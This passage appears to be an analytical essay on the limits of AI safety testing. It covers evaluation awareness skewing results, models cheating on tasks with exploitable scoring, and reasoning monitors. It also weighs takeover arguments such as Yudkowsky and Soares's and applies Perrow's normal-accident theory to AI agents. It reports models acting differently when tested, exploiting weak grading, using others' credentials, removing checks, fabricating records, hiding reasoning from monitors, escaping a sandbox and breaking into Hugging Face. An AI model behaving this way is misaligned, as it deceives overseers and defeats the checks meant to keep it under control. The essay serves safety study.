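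The models behaved worse when they suspected a test, the opposite of what one might expect. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The explanation seems to be what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for an attacker's trick.

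Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to the success rate, but telling them its correct purpose or a wrong one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions. The real cases matched the test only roughly, and six models from one company are a small sample.

The opposite bias also occurs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result is compatible with OpenAI's, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

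peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. It does suggest how a developer could be misled, however. On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, which looks like a large improvement in honesty. But it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice thinks that outside the traps the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often.

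Anthropic also looks for signs that a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. An investigator uses interpretability tools to review each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores whether this awareness influenced what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to indicate such an influence, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, so readers can't correct for it.

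Other developers have the same problem. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Running more tests doesn't solve this. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 of its safety tests. By the rule of three, the developer could normally claim a failure rate below 0.1%. But if the model recognised 80% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 600 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 0.5%. If it recognised all of them, the tests don't support any limit. The developer may not know how many it recognised, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

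Engineers can work with a biased instrument if they know the bias, as with a scale that always reads two kilos too heavy. The bias in AI tests varies a great deal, even between models from one company. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers would have to measure the bias again for every new model.

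Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published malicious software on a public site. A model that has learned to expect simulations may do real damage because it treats its actions as having no consequences.

One remedy is to monitor what models do in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that search for failures. The audits have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were in their way and fabricated records. But monitoring partly relies on reading a model's reasoning, which may become less informative. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. Monitoring also finds a failure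 only once it has begun, so it is enough only if the developer can recover from the failures it finds.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

Aviation became safe partly because people studied crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure until the cabin tore open. The cause was metal fatigue, and later designers allowed for it.

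Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers of superhuman AI would have no chance to learn from a serious failure and try again. Because developers grow models through training rather than design them, a model can end up with aims that nobody chose. People can detect and correct this while the model is too weak to escape their control. Once it is strong enough to take control permanently, its first serious failure could leave nobody able to correct it. Developers would therefore have to learn everything from weaker systems and succeed at the first attempt with the strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repair.

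Part of this argument is hard to dispute, since trial and error can't correct a mistake that ends the trials. The replies mostly question how such a system would come about.

Many critics expect capabilities to grow gradually, with serious but recoverable failures coming before irreversible ones, and Kapoor and Narayanan see the 2026 break-ins as evidence for this. Amodei also thinks developers can now learn a lot from current models. He writes that studying alignment in 2023 was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that models can now deceive and cheat well enough to be worth studying.

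Gradual growth doesn't fully answer the argument, because there would still be a first system capable of taking control, and its developers would never have tested their safeguards against such a system. Warnings also help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI continued its tests after several warnings. There may also be little time to act. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

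Another reply disputes the claim about aims. Amodei has criticised pessimists for tacitly assuming that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter in the forum thread *on the adolescence of technology* objects that the pessimists argue for this conclusion at length. Present models have a confusing mixture of tendencies, which counts against a simple version of the pessimists' view. But a model wouldn't need a single narrow goal to be dangerous, as the agents at Hugging Face showed when they pursued a test score. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei also calls belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, but this doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who think people can avoid the disaster by not building such systems.

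More practically, Amodei hopes that several imperfect methods will work together. Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry* quotes him as optimistic about a mixture of alignment training, interpretability, public disclosure, safeguards and rules. If five independent safeguards each missed a fifth of dangerous actions, together they would miss only about one in 3,000. But independence is hard to achieve, because a model that recognises tests and conceals its reasoning weakens the tests, the audits and the monitoring at once.

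Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, suggests using trustworthy AI systems to keep untrustworthy ones in check. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak expects this to fail on the current path. It would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had a different reason to doubt that good practice is enough, and it applies even if no part of the system has aims of its own. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because they have complex interactions and are tightly coupled. Complex interactions are those in which parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that each event quickly causes the next, leaving little time or slack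 to intervene.

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, but nobody in the control room understood how they were combining in time to prevent the meltdown.

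Safety devices can add to a system's complexity. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added to a reactor in Michigan as a precaution came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. Infobae describes a similar but minor case with AI, in which a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent mistook security alerts for messages and switched them off.

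Perrow also doubted that any organisation could meet the demands of both properties. He thought that complex interaction requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, whereas tight coupling leaves no time to improvise and so requires strict central procedures.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations replied that some organisations do run hazardous systems safely. La Porte and Consolini's *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) describes aircraft carriers that follow a strict hierarchy in quiet periods but let whoever has the relevant knowledge take charge when the deck is busy. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American nuclear arsenal, which should have been a good case for the high-reliability view because it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan found a long series of near misses, including some that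 the safety arrangements had helped to cause, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

Neither theory is easy to refute. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs for thirty years without a disaster, Perrow's supporters can reply that thirty years is too short. If a high-reliability organisation has a disaster, its admirers can conclude that it had stopped being one. Leveson and colleagues pointed out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the systems high-reliability researchers studied were often less tightly coupled than they seemed. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to have time to correct an error. This suggests that designers can make a system safer by adding slack.

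The attack on Hugging Face fits only half of Perrow's theory. The interaction was complex, because impossible tasks, a shared package service and an improvised message board combined in a way that OpenAI hadn't foreseen. But the coupling was loose, because two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the break-in, which gave staff plenty of time to stop the tests.

Future accidents may leave people less time to respond. In 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. At a steady rate of loss, the firm would have lost about $290 million before OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts would have required anyone to act. A system that works this fast needs an automatic stop or an enforced delay before any action that people can't undo.

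### How far established practice reaches

These doubts matter much more for some uses than for others.

| Use | Can people specify a failure? | Do tests predict behaviour in use? | Can people recover and learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent with payment limits | Yes, mostly | Well enough, and the limits don't depend on them | Yes, after a small loss |
| Loan agent | Partly, as fairness measures conflict | Fairly well for applicants like past ones | Only if someone finds the wrongful refusals |
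| Coding agent inside a frontier developer | Only for some actions | Less well as models recognise more tests | Usually, so far |
| AI able to escape human control | Not in general | Nobody can check in advance | Possibly not |

For the refund agent, established practice covers most of the risk. Models still sometimes follow hidden instructions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in tests by the company Gray Swan, such attacks succeeded against one Nvidia model 94.3% of the time and against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Even at 2.3%, a persistent thief would probably fool the model eventually. But the payment system would still block any payment over $100 or to a different card, so the shop doesn't need to know why the model was fooled.

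This works only if the agent can't get around the limits the way OpenAI's agents got around their sandbox. The shop can avoid most of that danger by letting the agent submit only an order number and an amount. If the shop later lets the agent write and run its own code, the agent will have far more ways around the limits, even with the same model.

In using its loan agent, the bank has to choose between conflicting measures of fairness and find the good applicants it turned away. These difficulties have little to do with superhuman AI. Existing methods can do much of this work. For example, independent reviewers can check a random sample of refusals, but the bank has to be willing to pay for it.

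A frontier developer's coding agents are a harder case. They need broad permissions to be useful, and Mowshowitz reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Isolation and restricted permissions are still worth having, but the developer is relying on barriers that its own models are getting better at defeating, and it can't be sure that a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well in use.

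These doubts apply fully to a system that could permanently escape human control. A developer might have built ten models, each more capable than the last, without any of them escaping. Even if the next model were exactly like those ten, their record could rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance of escape above about 26%. The next model would also be more capable than all of them, so the record is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.
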